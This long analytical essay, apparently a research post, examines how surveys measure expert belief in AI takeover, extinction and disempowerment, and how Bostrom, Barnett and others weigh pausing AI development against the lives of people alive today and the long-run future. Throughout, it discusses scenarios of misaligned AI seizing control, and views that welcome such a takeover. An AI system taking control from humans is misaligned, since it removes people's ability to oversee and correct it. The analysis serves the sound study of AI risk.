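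Pete has trouble with the phrase "similarly permanent and severe". The disempowerment he expects is permanent, but "severe" is ambiguous. He should answer 80% if it means that humans lose all their power, and 5% if it means that the outcome is about as bad as extinction.

Ruth, Lena and Pete could therefore all give a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and a journalist might describe all three as unworried about takeover, even though Lena and Pete expect one. On the extinction question, Lena gives the same 80% as Omar, although she hopes for that outcome and he dreads it. Pete's answer could match either Omar's or Ruth's.

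Asking the same person both questions helps only a little. Someone who answers 5% to both could be Ruth or Pete, and someone who answers 80% to both could be Omar or Lena. Someone who answers 5% to the first and 80% to the second could be Lena or Pete.

Questions about concern have the same problem. AI Impacts also asked how much concern 11 AI-related scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people might be concerned about a scenario because it is especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and that their results can't show which. So a high score for deepfakes isn't evidence that researchers think deepfakes would be worse than an AI takeover.

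### The narrower question that drew a higher answer

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. These answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe with that specific cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI in general.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* suggests two explanations for why respondents rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI in general. One is noise, since different people answered each question. The other is the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging something likely because it fits a familiar picture. Many people can picture humans losing control of a machine, but the general case is vaguer and harder to picture.

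The medians make the gap look larger than it is. According to the LessWrong commentary, hardly anyone gives an answer like 7%, so the median is usually either 5% or 10%. It is 5% if 47% of respondents answer 10% or more, and 10% if 51% do. The commentary's estimate of the "real" median is about 8%.

Noise could easily explain the gap in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version. It is a weaker explanation for the gap in 2023, when 1,321 people answered the general version and 661 answered the narrower one. The 2023 means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

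Mentioning loss of control may have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated the chance of catastrophe *if* humans couldn't control AI, which could well be higher than the overall chance.

Loose reporting adds to the confusion. In the post announcing the 2022 results, Grace called one result the chance of "x-risk" and the other the chance of "human extinction", although both versions of the question described the same outcome. One reader said they saw nothing odd in the two medians before checking the wording, because existential risk is a broader category than extinction.

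Other writers leave out disempowerment entirely when they describe survey results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, but it reports the 2023 survey's mean of 14.4% as an "extinction risk". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines about researchers who saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

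In the FAQ, Grace agrees that this shorthand can mislead. The survey doesn't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments. This reading is more cautious than the one in the 2022 announcement.

### Two surveys of people who work on AI risk

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is very worried about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. In both, he asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because of too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Among the 44 people who replied, the median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were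 about 30% and 40%.

These questions don't mention takeover, extinction or disempowerment. Lena, who welcomes takeover, would give a low answer although she expects humanity to die out. Pete's answer is harder to guess. He thinks humans would live comfortably, but we can infer little from that about what AIs would do with the rest of the universe, so he might still expect the future to lose most of its value.

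Respondents also had to decide how large a loss is "drastic". In the later discussion, Bensinger said he would count losing 10% of the future's potential as an existential catastrophe. A reader quoted a stricter definition, which requires that very little of the potential remain. Bensinger had left the threshold vague partly because many of the AI disasters he had in mind would destroy more than 98% of the future's value, so the exact cut-off would hardly matter for them. But the cut-off matters a great deal to someone who thinks an AI-run future would be worth half as much as a human-led one. Bensinger later said he would probably give a number if he ran the survey again.

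The respondents' comments show how much their answers depended on how they read the questions. One answered 50% to the second question, counting the possibility that the future falls short because nobody ever builds advanced AI, but said a narrower reading would give about 15%. Another pointed out that the people deploying an AI might want something bad, so it could be better if the AI disobeyed them. That respondent answered 56% but would have answered 38% if taking the question literally.

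In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on catastrophic risks, instead asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

This question is closer to a pure probability claim, since it leaves out the word "severe" and doesn't mention value. It also doesn't mention AI. One attendee said most of their probability of extinction came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

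Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as we know them were gone. Another excluded cases where people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of their values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this might not make the future bad. So at least one real respondent holds a view much like Pete's.

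The 2026 median of 25% falls between Bensinger's two medians, but this doesn't show that people in the field hardly changed their minds in five years. The same views can produce different answers to questions about lost value and disempowerment. Suppose someone has always given AI takeover by 2100 a 50% chance and thought that half of takeovers would ruin the future. Ignoring other dangers, this person would answer about 25% to a question about lost value and 50% to a question about disempowerment.

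The two surveys also sampled different groups. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, 5 were MIRI staff, whose median answer to his second question was 70%. The 2026 respondents had chosen to attend a meeting about existential risk, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views. We therefore can't infer from either survey what AI researchers in general believe.

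The 2026 survey also asked which risks should receive more resources. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover, and 73% wanted to spend more on preventing people from seizing power with AI's help. Attendees could want to spend less on AI takeover and still think it likely and harmful, since they might have thought it already received enough attention. The same critic suspected that some attendees had imagined dividing a fixed budget while others had asked for more of everything.

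### Percentages, odds and lists of options

The answer format can change a survey's result far more than any of these differences in wording. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

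The follow-up changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the examples or the odds mattered more. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader expected the examples to have the larger effect. Another thought that odds alone would lower the answers, because people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery.

AI Impacts doubts that its survey respondents write "5%" when they mean something tiny. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. And respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher figures, though we might expect more thought to lower inflated estimates.

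These are good reasons to think that most researchers who answer 5% don't believe the chance is one in a million. They don't show that 5% is a stable estimate, since nobody asked the researchers to answer in odds. Grace and colleagues themselves say that large framing effects are evidence against treating even the average answers as an accurate guide.

A list of options can have a similar effect. Around the time of Bensinger's survey, another group of researchers asked people in the same field to choose the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Their question also covered people misusing AI, so the answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's question, which was about AIs not doing what their deployers wanted. Instead, the median was 10%, compared with 30% in his survey. Bensinger thought that so many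 low options might have made low answers seem normal. A member of the other team thought that Bensinger's respondents might have been influenced by knowing that he considered the risk high. Both could be right, and the other survey also had fewer respondents from MIRI.

Even reusing a question doesn't guarantee comparable answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. But the audience members had chosen to come, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

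The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and told Scientific American that many of its questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that respondents to some questions must assume that machines will outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey contains speculation about extinction but no explanation of how it would happen.

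Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the "extremely bad" question but not to the extinction question, which doesn't include it. An assumption is also harmless if everyone who reports the result repeats it. The 9% in the 2023 survey is the average chance of an extremely bad outcome *if* such machines exist, so someone who thinks they will probably never exist should expect a lower overall risk.

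Van Erven's point is harder to answer. AI Impacts named a cause in one version of its extinction question, and that version got the higher answers, so specifying how extinction would happen can change the result. It might be better to ask about several causes and report each answer separately.

Grace replied to the critics that it matters whether AI researchers worry about existential risk at all. The survey is quite good evidence of that. Critics suspected that worried people were more likely to take part, but the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. So it is hard to say that only a worried minority takes the risk seriously, whatever outcome the respondents had in mind.

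### Questions that keep the two claims apart

A more recent survey avoids some of these problems by asking about deaths. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid.

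A question about deaths doesn't require anyone to decide how bad an outcome must be before it counts, because in principle anyone could count the dead. The two scenarios also help to show how much of the disagreement is about the speed of AI progress. But the question would miss the takeovers that Lena and Pete expect, since few people die in them, and it could include a mass killing by people who use AI as a weapon. It is a good question about deaths, but a survey about takeover needs other questions too.

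Three questions would cover the main parts of both claims:

1. **Takeover.** How likely is it that, by the end of 2100, AI systems will have decisive control over the future and humans will be unable to take it back? Include peaceful takeovers, and include any that you would welcome.
2. **Deaths.** Suppose that such a takeover has happened. How likely is it that a person picked at random from everyone alive just before it will die because of it?
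3. **Value.** Suppose again that it has happened. Let an empty universe be worth 0 and the future you would expect if humans had stayed in control be worth 100. How much is the AI-run future worth on average, leaving out any harm to people who were alive at the time of the takeover? You may answer below 0 or above 100.

The first question doesn't use the words "catastrophe", "doom" or "severe", and it explicitly includes a takeover that Lena would be glad to see. The answer to the second is the expected share of people who would die, which Greenblatt puts at about half. The answer to the third, divided by 100, is the relative value *v*. The third question leaves out harm to people alive at the time so that nobody counts their deaths twice.

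The table below shows how the four respondents might answer, and its last two columns combine their answers. Expected deaths are the chance of takeover times the chance of death. The expected long-run loss is, as before, the chance of takeover times 1 − *v*.

| Respondent | Takeover | Deaths | Value | Expected deaths | Expected long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5% | 80% | 10 | 4% | 4.5% |
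| Omar | 80% | 80% | 10 | 64% | 72% |
| Lena | 80% | 10% | 120 | 8% | A gain of 16% |
| Pete | 80% | 5% | 60 | 4% | 32% |

Ruth and Pete both expect AI takeover to kill 4% of people, but their other answers show that they agree on very little. If they learned that a takeover was certain, Ruth would raise her figure to 80%, while Pete would raise his only to 5%. Lena and Omar no longer look alike, because their answers to the second and third questions are so different.

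Analysts should multiply each person's answers together before averaging across people. The four respondents' average chance of takeover is about 61%, and their average chance of death given takeover is about 44%. Multiplying those averages gives a 27% chance of death from takeover, but the average of the four products is 20%. The first figure is too high because three of the four expect a takeover, and two of those three expect it to kill few people. Researchers should publish the individual answers as well as the averages, because readers can't make this correction from the averages alone.

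The average long-run loss is about 23%, which doesn't match the view of any of the four respondents. It combines Omar's near-total loss with Lena's gain, so a report should show the spread of answers next to any average.

Some respondents will want to treat violent and peaceful takeovers differently, as Barnett does. A longer survey could ask for the chance of each and repeat the second and third questions for both. Expected deaths would then be the chance of a violent takeover times the chance of death in one, plus the same product for a peaceful takeover. The survey could also ask how much worse off the survivors would be. To check for framing effects, half the respondents could give their probabilities as percentages and half as odds.

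People may still find it hard to suppose that a takeover has happened when they think it very unlikely. Some of the superforecasters who gave Carlsmith's last premise a low probability seem to have had this trouble. Survey designers can check for it by asking directly, at the end, for the chance that a takeover happens by 2100 and kills a person picked at random from those alive just before it. Ruth should answer 4%. If her doubts about takeover had affected her answer to the second question, she might have put 4% there too, instead of 80%. Multiplying that by her 5% chance of takeover would give 0.2%, and the mismatch with her direct answer of 4% would show that she had counted the same doubt twice.

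## Weighing a pause by the lives of people alive today

Many people want an estimate of takeover risk because they have to decide whether to slow AI down. But if advanced AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, an earlier launch might save people who would die during a pause. Someone who counts only people alive today has to weigh those deaths against the ones a takeover might cause.

### Bostrom's break-even risk

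In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he puts the average remaining life of people alive today at about 40 years. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007) before dying from an accident or something similar.

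Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. With a 95% risk of dying at once, the average person would still have a life expectancy of 70 more years (0.05 × 1,400) instead of 40.

The threshold depends heavily on how much life AI could add. If superintelligence cured many diseases but did little about ageing, it might add only 20 years, for a total of 60. The condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk falls to 33%.

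The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year of life now. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3% a year. By his formula, the 1,400-year prospect is then worth about 33 years and the 40-year prospect about 18, so the threshold drops to 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise to 72%.

All of these thresholds compare launching now with never launching. Someone who could launch next year with much less risk would have no reason to accept a 97% risk today.

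### An argument that needs neither optimistic claim

Most of the optimistic arguments so far rest on the claim that takeover is unlikely or the claim that it would not be bad, but Bostrom's calculation needs neither. By his calculation, even if the launch has a 90% chance of ending in a takeover that kills everyone, launching still beats never launching, because everyone alive today will die without it too. He therefore compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which nobody needs to play.

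Since catastrophe here means that everyone dies, the calculation doesn't use the indifference premise. The relative value *v* of an AI-run future doesn't appear in it, so the answer is the same whether *v* is 0 or 1. The calculation leaves out future generations, and anyone who treats it as a complete guide to policy has to add a reason for doing so. They could say that people who don't yet exist don't count, that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, or that AIs would do as well with the future as we would, which is the indifference premise.

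The calculation also leaves out any harm to living people short of death. Bostrom writes that the highest tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be above 97%, "plausibly as high as 100%", because misaligned AIs might not kill everyone. Suppose they were certain to take over and would kill half of humanity, in line with Greenblatt's guess. Launching would then beat never launching only if the survivors lived for more than 80 years on average, since half of 80 is the 40 years people would average without a launch. So the 100% figure holds only if AIs that had just killed four billion people let the rest live much longer than they otherwise would have. The calculation also gives no weight to the survivors' loss of power. At this point the argument relies on a claim about how bad takeover would be.

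### Why very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch

In practice the choice is usually when to launch, so Bostrom adds time to the model. With each year of waiting, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, but some people die of other causes and miss the long life.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 45%, so 5 more people in every 100 survive the launch. In Bostrom's model, 1 person in 40 dies during that year, but about half of them would have died in the launch anyway. Waiting therefore loses only a little over 1 person in 100 who would otherwise have survived, so it is clearly worth it. As the risk falls, each further year of research saves fewer people. Once the risk is down to about 19%, another year would save about 2 people in 100 and lose about 2, so it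 is time to launch.

The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and its formula gives the risk at launch. The risk starts at 50% in every row.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | About a year | 0.5% |

When research is very slow, a year of waiting saves 0.5% of people but loses more than 1%, so there is no point in waiting. When research is very fast, it soon removes nearly all the risk, so further waiting gains little. The best wait is longest when research speed is between these extremes. This pattern depends partly on how much we value the distant future. With a 3% discount rate, the best wait in the top row goes from nothing to 29 years.

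Bostrom then drops the assumption that research goes at a steady pace. Until AGI (AI that can match people at nearly all mental work) exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He also considers pass-or-fail safety tests. With these, the best plan has no fixed launch date, and developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

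So even a calculation that ignores future generations can support a pause. It favours a late and fairly short one.

### Barnett's two delays

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) thinks that delaying AI by one year would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but that delaying it by ten years to cut the risk by one point would not be.

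Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. The one-year delay, which cuts the risk by 10 points, would therefore cause up to 62 million deaths and prevent 800 million. The ten-year delay, which cuts it by 1 point, would cause up to 620 million and prevent 80 million. Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths over the ten years is too high at the current rate, but he is right about both cases. To break even, a delay must cut extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts.

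This count treats all deaths as equal, which is fair if AI would give everybody another 1,400 years regardless of age. If AI added only 20 years, an old person who died during the pause might lose about 20 years, while the average victim of a lethal takeover would lose 60. To break even, a pause would then need to cut the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point per year.

We can also compare life expectancies, as Bostrom does. The table gives the average number of years that people alive today could expect to live if launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction.

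| Delay | Launch now | Launch after the delay, with Bostrom's death rate | Launch after the delay, with 170,000 deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, risk falls to 10% | 1,120 | 1,230 | 1,251 |
| Ten years, risk falls to 19% | 1,120 | 892 | 1,056 |

The last two columns differ because in Bostrom's model 1 person in 40 dies every year, or about 200 million people in the first year, which is more than three times the real number. Forty years is a reasonable average for how long people have left, but most people are fairly young, so most of the deaths will come later. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

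The difference doesn't affect Barnett's two cases, but it can change the answer for cases between them. With Bostrom's death rate, a ten-year delay would lower life expectancy to 1,099 years even if it removed the whole 20% risk. At the current death rate, the same delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just over six percentage points. The current rate is the better guide for a ten-year delay, though it would become less accurate over several decades as today's population aged.

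Barnett doubts that any delay would make AI much safer. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found problems and fixed them, and that stopping development mostly interrupts this process. titotal, who devised the bullseye framework, agreed in the discussion that society learns by using a technology, but found this an odd reason to speed up AI, since faster change leaves people less time to adapt. Learning from failures also works only if humanity survives them. This part of the disagreement is about how a delay would affect the probability of takeover, which the calculation can't determine.

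A pause may also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including coming too early and discrediting later ones, pushing research into secret military programmes, and turning into a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead over its rivals, partly because such a pause ends by itself when somebody catches up. Barnett's one-year delay raises life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,251 years at the current death rate. If the delay had an 11% chance of becoming permanent, leaving everyone with an average of 40 years, the gain would disappear.

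### If a takeover would leave half of humanity alive

Both of Barnett's cases are about extinction. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity, and we count the survivors' disempowerment as no harm, preventing one saves half as many lives. A one-year delay that cuts the risk of takeover by ten percentage points would save 400 million lives, still far more than the 62 million lost to the delay. The ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one point would save only 40 million, so it looks even worse than it did in the extinction case.

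Smaller benefits are easier to outweigh. Suppose a one-year delay cuts the chance of takeover by one percentage point. The table uses the earlier formula for harm to people alive now, which combines deaths with survivors' losses. It measures the benefit in whole lives, so two people who each lose half the value of their remaining life count as one life lost.

| What the takeover does | Harm per person | Benefit of the delay | More than the 62 million it costs? |
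|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 1 | 80 million | Yes |
| Kills half, and survivors lose nothing | 0.5 | 40 million | No |
| Kills half, and survivors lose four-fifths | 0.9 | 72 million | Yes |
| Kills half, and survivors get 40 years, not 1,400 | 0.99 | 79 million | Yes |

The delay is worthwhile in every row except the second. That row assumes that the survivors get everything a successful launch would have given them, including the 1,400 years, and lose nothing by being powerless. The last row shows how demanding this assumption is. Survivors who lived out ordinary lives in peace would be no worse off than people are today, but they would lose 97% of the years that a successful launch offered them.

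An analyst who replaces "everyone dies" with "half die" should therefore say what happens to the other half. If the survivors suffered a fate worse than death, a delay would be worth more than in any row of the table.

### Two economic models that reach different answers

In a 2024 paper, the economist Chad Jones framed the choice in terms of economic growth. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a fixed chance of causing human extinction each year. Suppose that each year the AI makes everyone 10% richer and has a 1% chance of killing them. At first the extra wealth may be worth the risk. But people who are already rich gain less from another 10% and still have their lives to lose, so at some point the planner switches the AI off. The best time to switch it off depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value.

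The planner accepts far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. Another year of life may still be valuable to someone who already has all the money they could use, so the benefit of extra years diminishes more slowly than the benefit of extra money. Bostrom's calculation is mostly about extra years of life, which is one reason its thresholds are so high.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assign a level of human welfare to each possible outcome of building AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They set out the outcomes as a tree. The AI arrives with probability *p*₁ and takes over with probability *p*₂. Its goals are misaligned from the start with probability *p*₃. If they are aligned at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change with probability *p*₄. The chance of doom is the sum of the two bad branches:

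*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

With invented values of 80%, 90%, 30% and 20%, the first branch comes to about 22% and the second to about 10%, for a total of 32%.

Takeover itself isn't bad in this tree. With *p*₃ and *p*₄ both at zero, the chance of doom would be zero even if takeover were certain. Growiec and Prettner think an explosion of economic growth requires AI takeover, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. In their best outcome, "cornucopia", humans can no longer interfere with the AI's decisions but become enormously rich. Yet they count "permanent disempowerment" as doom, alongside extinction. Humans lose control in both cornucopia and disempowerment, so the difference in their model is whether people survive and prosper. A reader who thinks powerlessness is bad in itself would have to lower the value of cornucopia.

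They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and would often choose not to build the AI at all if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. The exception is when there is no limit to how good a year of life can become as people get richer. In a simplified example, if a year of cornucopia could be worth at most twice a year of life today, the planner should refuse any risk above 50%, since (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. If it could be worth at most 1.2 times as much, the highest acceptable risk would be about 17%. If its value had no limit, enough wealth could justify almost any risk.

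Growiec and Prettner's planner is more cautious than Bostrom's partly because the two models differ on what happens if AI isn't built. In Bostrom's model, everyone now alive will die before long without AI. Growiec and Prettner add up human welfare over unlimited time, and without AI, humanity carries on. Individual people still die, but the model doesn't count their deaths as a loss that AI could prevent. A reader who finds one paper alarming and the other reassuring should check this difference before looking for a disagreement about AI.

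### Who gains and who loses

An average can hide large differences between people. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. On his formula, someone with 8 years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 55 years left should want to wait 12 years, until the risk has fallen to about 14%.

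Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch. He rejects the opposing view that a life is more or less complete at about seventy, which would give the young a stronger claim to safety. He argues that people may value later years less mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with them, and that superintelligence might cure both.

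One commenter on the paper questioned the assumption that everyone would get the longer life. If only one person in ten received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40). The threshold would still be high, at 77%. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years, so any risk would be a loss for them. Bostrom says questions like whether the leading country would benefit most are outside the scope of his paper.

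Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can represent the expected share of people who die. If so, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that. Bostrom replied that his first model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, and they also count against deciding by life expectancy alone.

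Developers' interests can differ from everyone else's too. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A safety technique that makes a launch somewhat less dangerous could therefore persuade a selfish developer to go ahead, so spreading such techniques might not always make the world safer.

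### What people want besides a longer life

In the discussion under Bostrom's paper, Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. He said that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said the wish for the world to go on belonged in a separate analysis of the long-run future, which he had put off and might never write.

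The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects more strongly. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also says that nobody should take such a step without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point that billions of people would be put at risk without having agreed to it.

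Some critics thought it a mistake to consider only people alive today. One commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way, and gave the example of a medieval king with an elixir that has a 95% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of giving them all 1,400 years of life. By this reasoning the king should make everybody drink it, and if he had, we would almost certainly not exist. Bostrom answered that this was not his overall view, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also thought that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

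Other readers objected that superintelligence isn't the only possible way to live longer. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would greatly reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AI might lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten would now. But as one commenter complained, he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

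### How people may use the result

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote it informally as a case for acceleration anyway, then retreat to the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom called this plausible, and said he had no particular talent for keeping to a message. Häggström, who is angrier, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, and dreads the paper reaching policymakers.

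The economics blog Marginal Revolution soon brought the abstract to a wider audience in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract mentions the "person-affecting stance", but only after the comparison with surgery, and a reader new to the subject may not realise that this stance leaves out everyone who hasn't been born.

Häggström, a careful critic, reports that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk of doom, but he does not give all the conditions. The paper recommends this only when safety research is making little or no progress and future years count as much as present ones. With no safety progress and Bostrom's 3% discount rate, it recommends never launching at that risk.

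## Weighing a pause by the long-run future

Bostrom's calculation for people alive today leaves out everyone who might live later. Once we count them, we also have to include the relative value *v* of an AI-run future, and whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on the indifference premise.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom himself made the best-known case for counting future people. His 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* points out that stars are already burning with nobody using their energy. If humanity will one day settle other galaxies and fill them with people living good lives, each year of delay prevents a year's worth of those lives. Barnett cites Bostrom's estimate that this future could eventually support far more than 10²³ lives, so even a short delay would prevent an enormous number of them.

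Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction matters far more than speed. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years and each year would be about as good as the next. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of the total value, while extinction would lose nearly all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for a delay of 10 million years (1% of a billion). A ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

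Delay may lose us even less than this. Because the universe is expanding, anything that leaves Earth today can reach only places within about 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year, which puts roughly three more galaxies permanently out of reach and reduces the reachable volume by about one part in 5.5 billion. In a 2024 exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt similarly estimated that speeding up AI by a year would gain one part in 10 billion of the available resources.

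A delay uses up a larger share of a short future than of a long one. Tarsney notes in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that even a civilisation that ended when the Sun made Earth too hot for complex life could last some 500 million years. It might not last nearly that long, but a small chance of a very long future can make the average long. With a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and a 99% chance of ending soon, the average is still about 10 million years, and a ten-year delay uses up only a millionth of it.

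### The "catastrophe of replacement"

Barnett accepts that Bostrom's reasoning applies to an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life. But AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably still exist afterwards, and he thinks they would probably build their own civilisation, which might spread through the universe. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he sees it as local and short-term, not astronomical. He therefore thinks we should weigh the risk to those eight billion people against the good AI could do them.

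In an earlier essay, Barnett used the same contrast to criticise the usual argument for a pause, which combines *Astronomical Waste* with the claim that a pause would make AI takeover less likely. He said the argument works only if an AI civilisation would be worth much less than a human one, a premise that advocates of a pause seldom argue for. He allowed that someone could make a proper utilitarian case for delay, for example by arguing that the AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering.

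*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". AIs built on Earth fit that description, so if they replaced us, that would not count as extinction. It would still be an existential catastrophe if they did little of value with the universe. Barnett is right that the argument about asteroids doesn't automatically apply to AIs, but it does apply if *v* is well below 1.

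The contrast between asteroids and AIs is also less sharp than it looks. Greenblatt told Barnett that if all intelligent beings on Earth died out, intelligent life would probably evolve again within 300 million years. If the future would have lasted a billion years, and the new species used the remaining 700 million as well as we would have, the asteroid would have destroyed only 30% of the future's value.

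On the other hand, some AI disasters would leave neither humans nor AIs to continue civilisation. One reader of Barnett's essay noted that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AIs could survive without humans. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop too. That would be misuse rather than takeover. Another reader doubted that AIs would build a civilisation even if they did replace us. This reader's "random guess" was a 50% chance that the AIs would have only brief mental states that come and go with particular tasks. If AIs of that kind created nothing of value, and any other kind did as well as humans, *v* would be 0.5.

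### How close to 1 does *v* have to be?

If we count all the value in the long-run future, a pause is worthwhile when:

(cut in takeover risk) × (1 − *v*) × (share of the effect that lasts) > (share of value lost to delay)

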